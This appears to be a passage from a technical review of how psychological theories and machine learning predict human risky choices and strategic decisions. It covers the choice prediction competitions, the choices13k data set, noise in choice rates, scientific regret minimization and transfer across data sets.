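With only the raw description, the neural network was hardly better than guessing. Most of the improvement came from four quantities that need almost no psychology: the differences between the two options' expected values, standard deviations, lowest payoffs and highest payoffs. Used alone, they cut the random forest's error from 6.13 to 1.56. Ninety problems were apparently too few for the algorithms to learn that people respond to expected value, which is calculated by multiplying some inputs and adding the products. But the last reduction in the forest's error, from 1.42 to 0.70, depended on BEAST. The resulting forest was also the first model to beat BEAST by a statistically significant margin, which the competition winner had not done.

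Plonsky and colleagues also removed BEAST's mechanisms from the forest one at a time. With the 13 psychological features alone, the forest scored 0.98. Its score worsened to 1.68 without the features for expected value, and to 1.55 without those for how often each option pays more. Removing equal weighting, pessimism or sensitivity to gains and losses made much less difference, and removing the special treatment of dominant options improved the score to 0.94. The smaller changes could easily be specific to these 60 problems.

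### CPC18

The second competition, held in 2018, allowed both options to have up to ten outcomes, which raised the number of dimensions to 14. Plonsky and colleagues combined the 150 problems from CPC15 with 60 new ones to make 210 training problems, and kept another 60 for the test. In the experiments for the two competitions, 926 people made a total of 694,500 choices. Competitors had to submit working code before the organisers revealed the test problems, then run it on those problems and send in the predictions. The organisers checked the top ten submissions by rerunning their code.

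Of 46 registered teams, 20 submitted a model. Only one submission used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The winning team, which included Bourgin, Peterson and Griffiths, used the features from *Psychological Forest*, including BEAST's prediction, but replaced the random forest with gradient boosting. This method adds small decision trees one after another, each trained on the remaining errors. Plonsky and colleagues later named the winning model BEAST-GB.

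| Model | Place | MSE × 100 | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting with BEAST features | 1 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| Modified BEAST without machine learning | 2 | 0.59 | 22.7 |
| Psychological Forest | organisers' baseline | 0.66 | 19.8 |
| Revised BEAST | organisers' baseline | 0.70 | 18.5 |
| Entry without behavioural theory | 16 | about 0.84 | 15.2 |

A model's equivalent number of observations (ENO) is the number of people whose average choices in a problem would predict the next person's choices as well as the model does. Averaging more people's choices gives a better prediction, so a higher ENO means a more accurate model. The winner's ENO is about 24 people per problem.

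The ENO follows from the MSE. If choice rates vary between people with variance s², the average of k people has an expected squared error of s²/k. The model's MSE overstates its own error slightly, because it measures the distance to the average of the n people in the experiment, which is itself off by s²/n. Setting the two errors equal gives

ENO = s² / (MSE − s²/n)

In CPC18, n was 120, and the published scores imply an s² of about 0.113. The winner's ENO is therefore 0.113 / (0.00569 − 0.00094), or about 24. The theory-free entry's MSE in the table was calculated from its ENO with the same formula. Under this formula, a perfect model would still have scored about 0.09 on the table's scale.

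The runner-up was a modified version of BEAST that changed how much weight agents give to expected value and how much to imagined outcomes, depending on whether they get feedback and whether they might lose money. It also added noise where the predictions were extreme. The entries in third, fourth and fifth place were also modified versions of BEAST, and none used machine learning. So with 210 training problems, an algorithm that adjusted BEAST's components automatically did about as well as people who adjusted them by hand.

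### What the theory contributed

All seven entries that combined machine learning with theory used separate features for the theory's mechanisms as well as the overall prediction of BEAST or a close variant. Plonsky and colleagues found that the winner and their own Psychological Forest predicted worse without either the features or the prediction, in some cases much worse.

They then applied the same method to data from two earlier competitions about two-person games. In these games, the first player can end the game or let the second player decide both payoffs. The theory was a mixture of seven strategies, such as maximizing one's own worst payoff or minimizing the difference between the two players' payoffs. The data included 120 training games and 120 test games.

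| Model | MSE × 100, first players | MSE × 100, second players |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 0.853 | 0.415 |
| Random forest with strategies and the theory's prediction | 0.693 | 0.400 |
| The same without the theory's prediction | 0.768 | 0.462 |
| The same without the strategies | 0.985 | 0.735 |
| Winner of the original competition | 0.735 | 0.346 |

Here the separate strategies mattered more than the combined prediction. A forest given the theory's prediction and the raw payoffs, but not the strategies, did worse than the theory alone, so adding machine learning to a good theory can also make predictions worse. For second players, the full hybrid would have tied for fifth place, behind four entries that used behavioural ideas it lacked.

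The choice of theory mattered too. When Plonsky and colleagues gave a random forest one theory's prediction at a time, its ENO was 16.75 with BEAST and 7.57 with prospect theory. Prospect theory did worse even though it was designed for problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, and the researchers had fitted its parameters to 182 problems of this kind. The best-fitting loss-aversion parameter was only 1.14, about half of the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman measured, so their estimate did not carry over well to this broader set of gambles. Using more theories did not help the entry in 14th place, which added several versions of prospect theory and regret theory to Psychological Forest and scored 0.75, worse than the unmodified forest's 0.66.

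All these scores measure predictions of a group's average choices. CPC18 had a second track in which teams predicted how 30 individual people would choose in five problems each. Teams could see each person's choices in 25 other problems, as well as other people's choices in the five. The organisers' simplest baseline, which assumed that each person would choose like the average participant in the same problem, scored 9.40. None of the 12 submissions beat it, and the winner, which scored 9.41, worked in nearly the same way.

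### The prior network and the size of the test

Bourgin and colleagues' network, pretrained on BEAST and fine-tuned on the competitions' training problems, has lower errors than any model above. Its error on CPC15 was 0.53, 24 percent below the best Psychological Forest and 40 percent below the competition winner. On CPC18 its error was 0.48, 16 percent below the winner's 0.57 and 31 percent below BEAST's 0.70. (In the paper's text, the 16 percent is given as the improvement over BEAST.) By the formula above, an error of 0.48 would correspond to an ENO of about 29.

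The network achieved this from the raw description of each problem. The earlier neural network scored 7.39 with the same input. Part of that gap is due to the earlier network being much smaller and using default settings. But Thomas and colleagues could not get usable results from networks trained on the 2015 data alone, which suggests that pretraining accounts for most of it.

The competition entries were blind forecasts, but both test sets were public when Bourgin and colleagues built the network. They chose its design based on how well it performed on both BEAST's predictions and the paper's other data. They warn that researchers often use public test sets as unofficial validation sets, so successive models gradually adapt to those particular problems. This can happen without cheating, because researchers tend to develop and publish the versions that score well.

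The other difficulty is that the test is small. Bourgin and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 210 problems from a much larger set they had collected online, and computed BEAST's error on each sample. The error varied widely from sample to sample. It varied far less across samples of about 6,500 problems. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so on a test of only 60 problems it should be nearly twice as wide as on 210.

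Comparing two models on the same problems is more reliable than comparing scores from different tests, because a hard problem usually worsens both models' scores. But when the organisers resampled the 60 CPC18 problems, much of the ranking remained uncertain. The winner led the runner-up by 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.135 to 0.175. Fourteen entries were not significantly worse than the winner, including one that trailed it by 0.25. The theory-free entry was significantly worse, with an interval from 0.044 to 0.483. The much larger gap in CPC15 between BEAST and algorithms trained on raw descriptions is not in doubt.

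Bourgin and colleagues do not report an uncertainty interval for the prior network's lead of 0.09 over the CPC18 winner. If that lead is about as uncertain as the winner's lead over the runner-up, 60 problems are too few to establish it, and roughly 180 would be needed. If the winner's true lead over the runner-up is 0.02, establishing that lead would take about 3,600 problems.

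## Experiments with thousands of choice problems

To get a larger test, Bourgin and colleagues put 13,006 choice problems to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The data set, choices13k, contains 242,879 judgments and about 60 times as many problems as CPC18's training set. Holding out a fifth of it gives a test set of about 2,600 problems, compared with 60 in CPC18.

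### How choices13k differs from the competitions

The problems are a random sample from synth15, so they cover the same range as CPC15, and the workers saw a similar screen. To keep the cost down, the researchers cut the five blocks of five trials to two and no longer required the block with feedback to follow the one without. Each worker answered 16 problems with feedback and four without. About 16 people answered each problem, compared with about 120 in the competitions. A "judgment" must therefore be one person's answers to a problem, because there would be about four times as many single choices. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen in more than 80 percent of trials.

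Workers earned $0.75 plus 10 percent of one randomly selected reward. If that reward was negative, the bonus was zero, so nobody could lose money. This makes choices13k weaker evidence about loss aversion than about other aspects of choice, given that many people in Erev and colleagues' pilot study accepted hypothetical losses.

### The same network with and without the prior

Bourgin and colleagues trained two copies of their sparse network on growing portions of the data. One copy started from random weights and the other from the weights it had learned from BEAST's predictions on synth15. Both predicted the same held-out fifth of the problems, and the researchers repeated the comparison with ten different splits. (The MSEs in this section are not multiplied by 100, so CPC18's winning score of 0.57 would be 0.0057 here.)

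| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | MSE without the prior | MSE with the prior | Advantage of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 4% | 420 | 0.020 | 0.0138 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 2,600 | – | – | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | – | – | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | – | – | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00947 | 0.00945 | 0.00002 |

With about 100 problems, roughly the size of the CPC15 training set, the prior cut the error by more than half. Most of the advantage was gone by 2,600 problems, and at 10,400 it was too small to matter. Elsewhere in the paper, Bourgin and colleagues report an MSE of 0.0091 for a sparse network trained without the prior, which differs from the 0.00947 in the table by far more than the prior's final advantage. The prior still saved training time with the full data set, because the pretrained network needed fewer passes through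 the data.

The test was favourable to the prior because the human problems came from synth15, so the pretrained network had probably already learned BEAST's predictions for the problems the researchers then tested it on. Pretraining included none of the human answers, so the test is valid, but it does not show whether the prior helps with unfamiliar kinds of gamble.

Other algorithms also improved with more data. The next table compares their errors with those on CPC15. The algorithms again used only the raw description of each problem.

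| Algorithm | MSE on CPC15, 90 training problems | MSE on choices13k, about 10,400 training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0715 | 0.0227 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0552 | 0.0216 |
| Random forest | 0.0613 | 0.0141 |
| Neural network, fully connected | 0.0739 | 0.0103 |

With the prior, the neural network went from last place to first, as the bias-variance trade-off would suggest for the most flexible learner. After pretraining on BEAST, the sparse network needed human data on only about 420 problems to do slightly better than a random forest trained on 10,400.

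A prior therefore helps most when a study has hundreds of problems, and very little when it has ten thousand. These numbers of problems apply to choices between two gambles that a dozen numbers can describe. A task with more dimensions would probably need more data before the prior stopped helping, and few kinds of decision have a data set even as large as CPC18.

### How much of the error is noise

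The final error of 0.00945 looks poor next to the 0.0048 that the prior network scored on CPC18. But averages over 16 people are much noisier than averages over 120, and no model can predict that noise. The CPC18 scores implied a variance between people of about 0.113. If the online workers varied as much, the expected noise in choices13k is

0.113 / 16 ≈ 0.0071

or about three quarters of the network's error. The share would be 60 percent if the workers varied a fifth less than the competition participants, and 90 percent if they varied a fifth more.

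Subtracting the noise leaves an error of about 0.0024 for choices13k and 0.0039 for CPC18, so the network trained on more problems seems to be more accurate, despite its worse score. Its equivalent number of observations would be about 47, compared with 29 on CPC18. Its prediction for a new problem would therefore be closer to the true choice rate than the average choice of the 16 people who answered it.

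Noise of this kind adds the same expected amount to every model's MSE, so it does not favour one model over another, but it makes improvements look smaller than they are. With 1 percent of the data, the prior reduced the total error by 59 percent, but it reduced the part that a model could eliminate by roughly 72 percent.

### Theories with learned curves

With this many problems, researchers can also test a theory without guessing the exact shape of its curves. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) did this with 9,831 of the problems. Their networks kept each theory's formula but learned its curves, so they could test the best version of each theory the networks could find. The networks were trained on up to about 9,000 problems and tested on the other 1,000 or so.

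| Model | Value of gamble A | Agreement with the majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | sum of u(x)·p | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | sum of u(x)·π(p) | 82.33% |
| Value-based | any function of A's payoffs and probabilities | – |
| Context-dependent | no separate value; the network sees both gambles and predicts the choice rate | 84.81% |

Each model in the table includes the ones above it as special cases. If a more flexible model predicts new problems better, people's choices must have some regularity that the stricter one rules out. The last column gives the share of problems in which the model correctly predicted which gamble most participants chose. No model could reach 100 percent, because the majority in a sample of 16 people sometimes differs from the majority of all workers. By the noise estimate above, if 55 percent of all workers would choose a gamble, a sample of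 16 will favour the other one more than a quarter of the time.

The learned utility curve flattened for larger amounts and differed for gains and losses, much as theorists had proposed. After training on a quarter of the data, it predicted choices better than any of their formulas. The learned weighting curve overweighted small probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute the smaller effect partly to the wider range of problems, since the classic studies concentrated on problems likely to show overweighting.

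The ranking also depended on the amount of data. On data sets the size of earlier experiments, the cumulative version of prospect theory beat the original version, and BEAST beat every other model. With more data, the context-dependent network overtook BEAST, and the original version of prospect theory overtook the cumulative one, which can never value a gamble below another that is worse in every respect. None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simpler than people's behaviour.

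Allowing any function of a single gamble's payoffs and probabilities improved the predictions more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. But the largest gain came from giving the network both gambles at once. A value-based model gives a gamble the same value whatever the alternative is, so if it predicts that most people prefer A to B and B to C, it must also predict that most prefer A to C. The gain from including both gambles suggests that people's judgment of a gamble depends partly on the alternative.

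Peterson and colleagues then varied the information that the curves in prospect theory's formula could depend on. Letting the utility curve depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only slightly. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot, and adding the probabilities made little further difference. So the formula's basic step of multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results still seems to work, but the value of an amount such as $50 depends on the other amounts on offer.

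This finding led Peterson and colleagues to the mixture of theories, which blends two utility curves and two weighting curves. Although the model could have learned other shapes, one utility curve showed loss aversion and the other treated gains and losses alike. One weighting curve left probabilities unchanged and the other overweighted small ones. The highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility curve the model used. When one gamble is better in every respect, the model bypasses the curves and predicts a fixed choice rate learned from the data. That rate may partly reflect careless clicking by online workers.

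The mixture agreed with the majority in 84.15 percent of problems, close to the free network's 84.81, and needed less data than the free network to reach a given error. After further training on each person's choices, it also predicted individuals better than prospect theory, with an MSE of 0.058 against 0.063. Theory was therefore still useful for constraining the model's form, even with 9,000 problems. However, the free network may not be the limit of what is predictable, since Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB outperforms deep learning.

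### Games between two people

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues applied a similar approach to games, where the result of a choice depends on what someone else chooses. According to their 2024 preprint, 4,673 people made 93,460 choices in 2,416 games. Each player had two options, all payoffs were gains of 1 to 50 points, and players received no feedback between games.

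Suppose your option A pays 40 if the other player chooses C and 10 if they choose D, while your option B always pays 20. The other player gets 10 from C and 30 from D, whatever you do. If you assume they choose at random, A looks better because it pays 25 on average. Game theorists call this level-1 thinking. A level-2 player expects the other player to reason at level 1 and therefore choose D, so B is the better choice. B and D together form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

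Zhu and colleagues scored each theory by completeness, on a scale where a model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0 and an unconstrained neural network scores 100. The other models fall in between according to their MSE and the share of variance they explain.

| Model | MSE | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 50 percent every time | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 24% |
| Level-1 thinking with softmax noise and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
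| Level-2 thinking, with a network setting the noise for each game | 0.0109 | 96% |
| The same, with a network also setting the mix of levels | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 0.0073 | 100% |

The 24 percent score makes the Nash equilibrium look more accurate than it is, because Zhu and colleagues based that score only on variance explained. The equilibrium's MSE is almost twice that of predicting 50 percent every time.

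Sampling noise explains much of the remaining error here as well. Each person played a game only once, so the noise can be calculated from the choice rates and the roughly 39 people per game. It comes to about 0.0043. Subtracting it leaves an avoidable error of about 0.003 for the unconstrained network and 0.0175 for the level-1 model. The level-1 model's avoidable error is therefore nearly six times the network's, even though its completeness is 82 percent.

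Letting the noise vary from game to game closed most of the gap. The 96 percent model has two noise parameters, one for the player's own choices and one for how erratic the player expects the opponent to be, and the first mattered more. People seem to respond less sharply to payoffs in some games than in others. The formula is easy to interpret, but the networks that set its parameters are not, so Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the games that predicted the player's own noise. Choices were noisier when the two players' best possible payoffs were unequal, when payoffs varied more and when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. They were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff.

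The researchers combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. Players took longer over games with higher index scores and felt less certain about their choices, with modest correlations of 0.23 and 0.24. The index explains only about a third of the variation in the noise parameter, so the network evidently captured more of what makes a game hard than the listed features do.

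### Finding a theory's mistakes

To arrive at the mixture of theories, Peterson and colleagues looked for problems where a classic theory and the free network disagreed. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, set out the general method. A theorist normally improves a theory by studying its largest errors, but some of those errors come from noise. Let f be the true choice rate, g the theory's prediction and y the observed rate, with noise of variance σ². Then

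E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

where E stands for the average over problems. Only the first term on the right is the theory's fault. The problem gets worse as a data set grows, because among millions of observations the most extreme are likely to be flukes.

Scientific regret minimization replaces y with the prediction f̂ of a network trained on the same data:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

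If the last two terms sum to less than σ², the gap between theory and network reflects the theory's real mistakes better than the gap between theory and data does. The last term is the network's error, which shrinks with more data. By the estimates above, it is about 0.0024 in choices13k, compared with noise of 0.0071. Researchers cannot observe these terms directly, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the data set as large enough once the network predicted better than the theory. This test is only a rough substitute, because a network can predict better than a poor theory and still be less accurate than the data.

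They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot avoid a collision. They used about 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted penalties for the car having to swerve and for pedestrians crossing illegally. A softmax rule turned the totals into choice rates.

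The theory's prediction differed most from the data in a dilemma between killing four humans and killing a dog and three cats. Of 649 people, 99.4 percent chose to kill the humans, while the theory predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent chose to kill the humans, so the theory was probably right. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but a fault in the data seems more likely, because chance alone could hardly produce it with 649 people. A theorist who tried to explain the result would have been misled.

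The largest disagreements with the network involved humans crossing illegally in front of a car that could swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. The theory predicted that about 70 percent would let the humans die, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. About 30 percent did. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals in all circumstances, and then a similar rule favouring the young over the old.

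After four rounds of such changes, the theory predicted 76.8 percent of individual decisions, up from 75.6 percent and equal to the network. The gain is small because the original theory already predicted decisions well in most dilemmas. Six of the first rules added matched contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, such as male against female, so the method partly recovered the design of the experiment.

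Later rounds produced less obvious hypotheses, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in three preregistered experiments with new participants. People were less willing to save a criminal over a dog than other humans over a dog, by 11 to 28 percentage points. They also penalized a child less for crossing illegally when the child was alone than when an adult was present, although one of the four predicted differences was not significant. The third experiment confirmed that when the legality of a crossing is unclear, people give less benefit of the doubt to pedestrians they value less. These experiments are better evidence than the rise in accuracy, because the researchers made the predictions before they had the data.

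The method still needs a large data set and someone to spot the patterns. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) replaced both with language models. Centaur, a model trained on choices from many psychology experiments, supplied the predictions. A second model, Qwen3-32B, received the theory as computer code and the choices that Centaur predicted better than the theory did, then rewrote the code. In the test task, people judged which of two products was better from the ratings of four experts of differing reliability.

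After five rounds, the rewritten theories had an average score of 80.7, close to Centaur's 72.5, and the best reached 71.7. The score is the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter. Lower is better, and guessing at random on the 96 trials would give 133. Many of the rewritten theories gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which is plausible and easy to understand. But the best score came from 30 attempts at one simple task, and the researchers fitted and scored the theories on the same choices.

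### The limits of a single task

Peterson and colleagues repeated their main analyses on 1,000 further problems with new participants and got similar results. When Zhu and colleagues tested their models on the 500 new games, the most flexible readable model had an error of 0.0081, slightly lower than before. These are useful checks against overfitting, but they can't distinguish regularities that hold for people in general from ones that depend on the experimental conditions. The same algorithm generated the old and new games, and the new players came from the same website and played under the same rules for the same pay.

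Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, give an example of how hard it is to tell the two apart. They trained a network on the choices of 965 people who picked one of four doors 150 times while the rewards behind the doors slowly changed. The network predicted 72.3 percent of the choices of people left out of the training data, compared with 68.2 percent for a standard model in which people learn which door gives the best rewards. A second network that was not given the rewards predicted 69.9 percent, just by continuing the pattern of each person's recent choices.

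People may well fall into patterns when they are unsure which option is best, and the first network's advantage over the learning model was greatest when the doors paid similar amounts. But Fintz and colleagues point out that participants' pay did not depend on their performance, which may have made them less interested in the rewards. Running the same experiment with more participants would make the network more accurate but would not show which explanation is right. Repeating the task with pay that depends on the rewards would test this more directly.

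## Transfer between data sets and settings

Most of the tests so far used new problems of the same kind, and sometimes new participants from the same source. A new setting, such as another laboratory, an online platform or a different population, is a harder test.

Suppose 90 percent of the students in a laboratory choose the better gamble on easy problems. A model trained on their choices will predict 90 percent, and it will be right about new easy problems and about new students from the same university. Then online workers answer the same problems. Seventy percent of them choose as the students do, and the other 30 percent click at random. The share who choose the better gamble is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 percent, so the model is off by 12 percentage points on every easy problem. More laboratory data would not help, because the students' choices contain no information about how many workers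 click at random.

Most errors in this section are given as MSE × 100. On that scale, an error of 12 percentage points is 1.44. Bourgin and colleagues' network scored 0.53 on CPC15, so a change of 1.44 would be much larger than its advantage over other models.

### Laboratory choices and online choices

CPC15 and choices13k are well suited to testing transfer between settings. Their problems come from the same range, but students answered the CPC15 problems in a laboratory, while Mechanical Turk workers answered the choices13k problems online. Thomas and colleagues trained models on each data set and tested them on both, and on the CPC18 problems that share CPC15's format.

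They rebuilt Bourgin and colleagues' sparse network in three versions. They pretrained two on BEAST's predictions, then fine-tuned one of these on CPC15 and the other on choices13k. They trained the third only on choices13k. They did the same with Peterson and colleagues' context-dependent network, but left out the CPC15 version because it overfitted. The random forests in the table also received psychological features based on BEAST.

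| Model | Human training data | CPC15 test | CPC18 test | choices13k test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | CPC15 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Sparse network with the prior | CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Sparse network with the prior | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Sparse network without the prior | choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
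| Context-dependent network with the prior | choices13k | 1.83 | 1.95 | 1.34 |
| Context-dependent network without the prior | choices13k | 2.01 | 2.24 | 1.33 |

Scores are comparable within a column but not between columns, because choices13k has fewer people per problem and therefore noisier choice rates.

The network trained on CPC15 predicted CPC18 well, where the problems and students were new but the two universities were the same. On choices13k its error was 2.77, compared with 1.00 for the same network trained on choices13k. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The best network trained on choices13k had an error of 1.38 on CPC15, worse than BEAST, even though BEAST's parameters came from only 90 laboratory problems. Thomas and colleagues call this dataset bias, meaning that CPC15 and choices13k differ systematically in ways that the models learn.

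The context-dependent network predicted choices13k, its training source, equally well with and without the prior, but the prior reduced its error on CPC15 from 2.01 to 1.83 and on CPC18 from 2.24 to 1.95. Bourgin and colleagues could not have seen this benefit in their own comparison because they trained and tested on the same online data. However, BEAST's parameters came from students at the two universities that supplied the test data, so the prior already contained information about the new setting. It might help less in a setting that BEAST's parameters did not come from.

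The sparse network seems to have gained even more from the prior, but without it the network also did unusually badly on choices13k. Bourgin and colleagues found that the prior made almost no difference on choices13k with the full data set, so part of the gap may come from how Thomas and colleagues rebuilt and trained the network.

To find out where the students and the workers differed, the researchers trained a network on each group's choices and compared the two networks' predictions. A linear regression on the raw description of the gambles explained 12 percent of the variance in the gap between the predictions. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49 percent, and adding the psychological features raised it to 58. The most useful features all measured how much better one option was than the other. When one option was clearly better, the network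 trained on the workers' online choices made less extreme predictions.

The clearest cases are problems in which one gamble dominates the other. For example, a gamble that pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5, 5 and 90 percent dominates one that pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10, 5 and 85 percent. About 16 percent of the problems in choices13k are of this kind. In CPC15, people chose the dominant gamble 84 to 100 percent of the time in 95 percent of such problems. In choices13k, the range was 62 to 97 percent. Averages over 16 people vary more, which explains some of the wider range. But the network trained on choices13k smooths out much of that noise and still made no extreme predictions.

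Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online choices contained more decision noise, meaning randomness in how people choose. They added two kinds of noise to the laboratory-trained network. If p is the network's prediction, the adjusted choice rate is

P = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × q, where log(q / (1 − q)) = f × log(p / (1 − p))

A share g of the workers guesses. The rest choose as the students do, but with weaker preferences, because f is less than 1. Multiplying β by f in the softmax rule has the same effect. The best estimates were g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. With these values, a laboratory prediction of 100 percent becomes 86 percent, 95 percent becomes 76 percent, and 60 percent becomes 55 percent.

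The adjustment reduced the laboratory network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, closing about 70 percent of the gap to the best network trained on choices13k. But it raised the error on CPC15 from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the noise is specific to the online data.

However, the researchers estimated g and f from choices13k itself, so the result explains a failure of transfer after the fact. Someone predicting choices on a new platform would not know the two values in advance. A small pilot study might be enough to estimate them, since fitting two parameters takes far less data than training a whole network, but Thomas and colleagues did not test this.

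Noise may also help explain why the laboratory-trained random forest did better on choices13k than the laboratory-trained network, despite doing worse on CPC15. A forest averages over its training examples, which keeps its predictions away from the extremes. This makes its predictions worse when people choose consistently but better when their choices are noisy.

The workers may not have been careless. They had less money at stake than the students, which can also bring choice rates closer to 50 percent, and they had fewer trials with feedback. The data contain only choice rates, so they do not show whether workers guessed or had weak preferences. The laboratory is also not necessarily the better standard. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which laboratory participants often failed attention checks, and a comparison in which Mechanical Turk workers did better on a similar check.

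This complicates the theories that Peterson and colleagues derived from choices13k. Their mixture of theories uses a fixed choice rate for problems with a dominant gamble, which they estimated from online workers' choices. Their follow-up test also recruited its new participants online, through Prolific, so it could not show whether the same rate applies in a laboratory. However, neither kind of noise moves a choice rate across 50 percent. If noise is the main difference between the groups, conclusions about which gamble most people prefer should transfer better than predictions of exact choice rates.

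### A guarantee for new data sets

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) examined whether theories lose less accuracy than flexible algorithms in a new setting. It used 44 data sets from 14 papers, and each data set came from a different group of participants. Participants stated the certainty equivalent of a gamble with two outcomes, which is the sure amount they considered equally good. Thirty of the data sets came from a single study, one from each of 30 countries. The data sets ranged in size from 72 to 8,906 answers.

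The researchers compared expected utility theory, with one parameter, and cumulative prospect theory, with four, against a random forest and kernel regression. Kernel regression gives more weight to answers about similar gambles. Neither algorithm received any theory through features or pretraining.

When the models were trained and tested on the same group, the algorithms did slightly better. Each had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6 percent higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21 percent higher.

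Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one data set and tested it on another, for all 1,892 possible pairs. The table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The first column shows root mean squared error, the square root of the MSE, in dollars.

| Model | Error on the new data set | Error relative to the best fit by any model | Error relative to refitting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
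| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

In favourable cases the four models did about equally well, but in unfavourable cases the algorithms did about twice as badly as the others. The last column shows how much a model would gain from data on the new group. A random forest can gain a great deal. Expected utility gains little, since in 95 percent of pairs its error is at most 1.3 times what refitting would achieve.

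These ranges also come with a guarantee for a data set that nobody has collected yet. Adding a 45th data set to the 44 would increase the number of pairs from 44 × 43 = 1,892 to 45 × 44 = 1,980. If the new data set comes from the same source as the others, the error of a transfer to it is equally likely to be any of the 1,980 errors. At least 95 percent of the 1,892 known errors are no higher than their 95th percentile. The chance that the new error is no higher either is therefore at least 0.95 × 1,892/1,980, or about 91 percent. In general, with n data sets, r of them for training, and a percentile τ,

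P(new error ≤ τ-th percentile of known errors) ≥ τ × (n − r) / (n + 1)

The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so each range in the table has at least an 81 percent chance of containing the new error.

The guarantee holds for any model and any number of data sets, but only if the new data set is like a random draw from the same source. Data from another certainty-equivalent experiment might meet this condition, but data on a bank's customers choosing real investments would not. Andrews and colleagues therefore also let the new data set come from a different source, within a limit on how much the sources could differ. Whatever limit they chose, prospect theory's worst-case bound was no higher than the random forest's. Because data sets from the same paper may resemble one another, they also repeated the analysis using the 14 papers as units. The algorithms again transferred worse, although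 with so few papers the guarantee fell to 65 percent.

The algorithms had trouble mostly with new gambles, not new people. In the 30-country study, 29 groups valued the same 27 gambles and the other group valued 23 of them. Theories and algorithms had almost identical ranges of error in transfer between these countries.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups. The first group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and the second group values it at $4. The third group values a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent, and $10 otherwise, at $11. When fitted to the first group's answer, expected utility theory and a decision tree both predict $3 for the second group, which is $1 too low. The tree also predicts $3 for the third group's gamble, which always pays at least $10, because $3 is the only answer in its training data. Expected utility theory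 fits the first group's answer if the utility of an amount x is about x^0.58. It then predicts about $10.90 for the third group, close to the group's answer of $11.

The variety of the training gambles also mattered in the real data. In three of the data sets, the prizes stayed the same and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for all other pairs of training and test sets. These three were the training sets in 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or about 7 percent, so they could account for much of the difference at the 95th percentile. Training on three data sets instead of one also narrowed the gap between the theories and the algorithms.

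This is consistent with the results for choices13k. Its problems came from the same range as those in CPC15, but the people and conditions were different, and BEAST did nearly as badly as the network trained on laboratory choices. A good theory helps a model extrapolate to new gambles, but it doesn't predict how attentive or well paid the participants will be.

### BEAST-GB outside the competitions

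BEAST-GB, the winner of CPC18, combines a theory with a flexible algorithm. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that BEAST-GB generalizes to experiments outside its training data. The figures below are from the paper's April 2024 preprint. Bourgin and Peterson, who led the two main studies of choices13k, are co-authors. The preprint acknowledges that models can falter outside the context in which they were trained.

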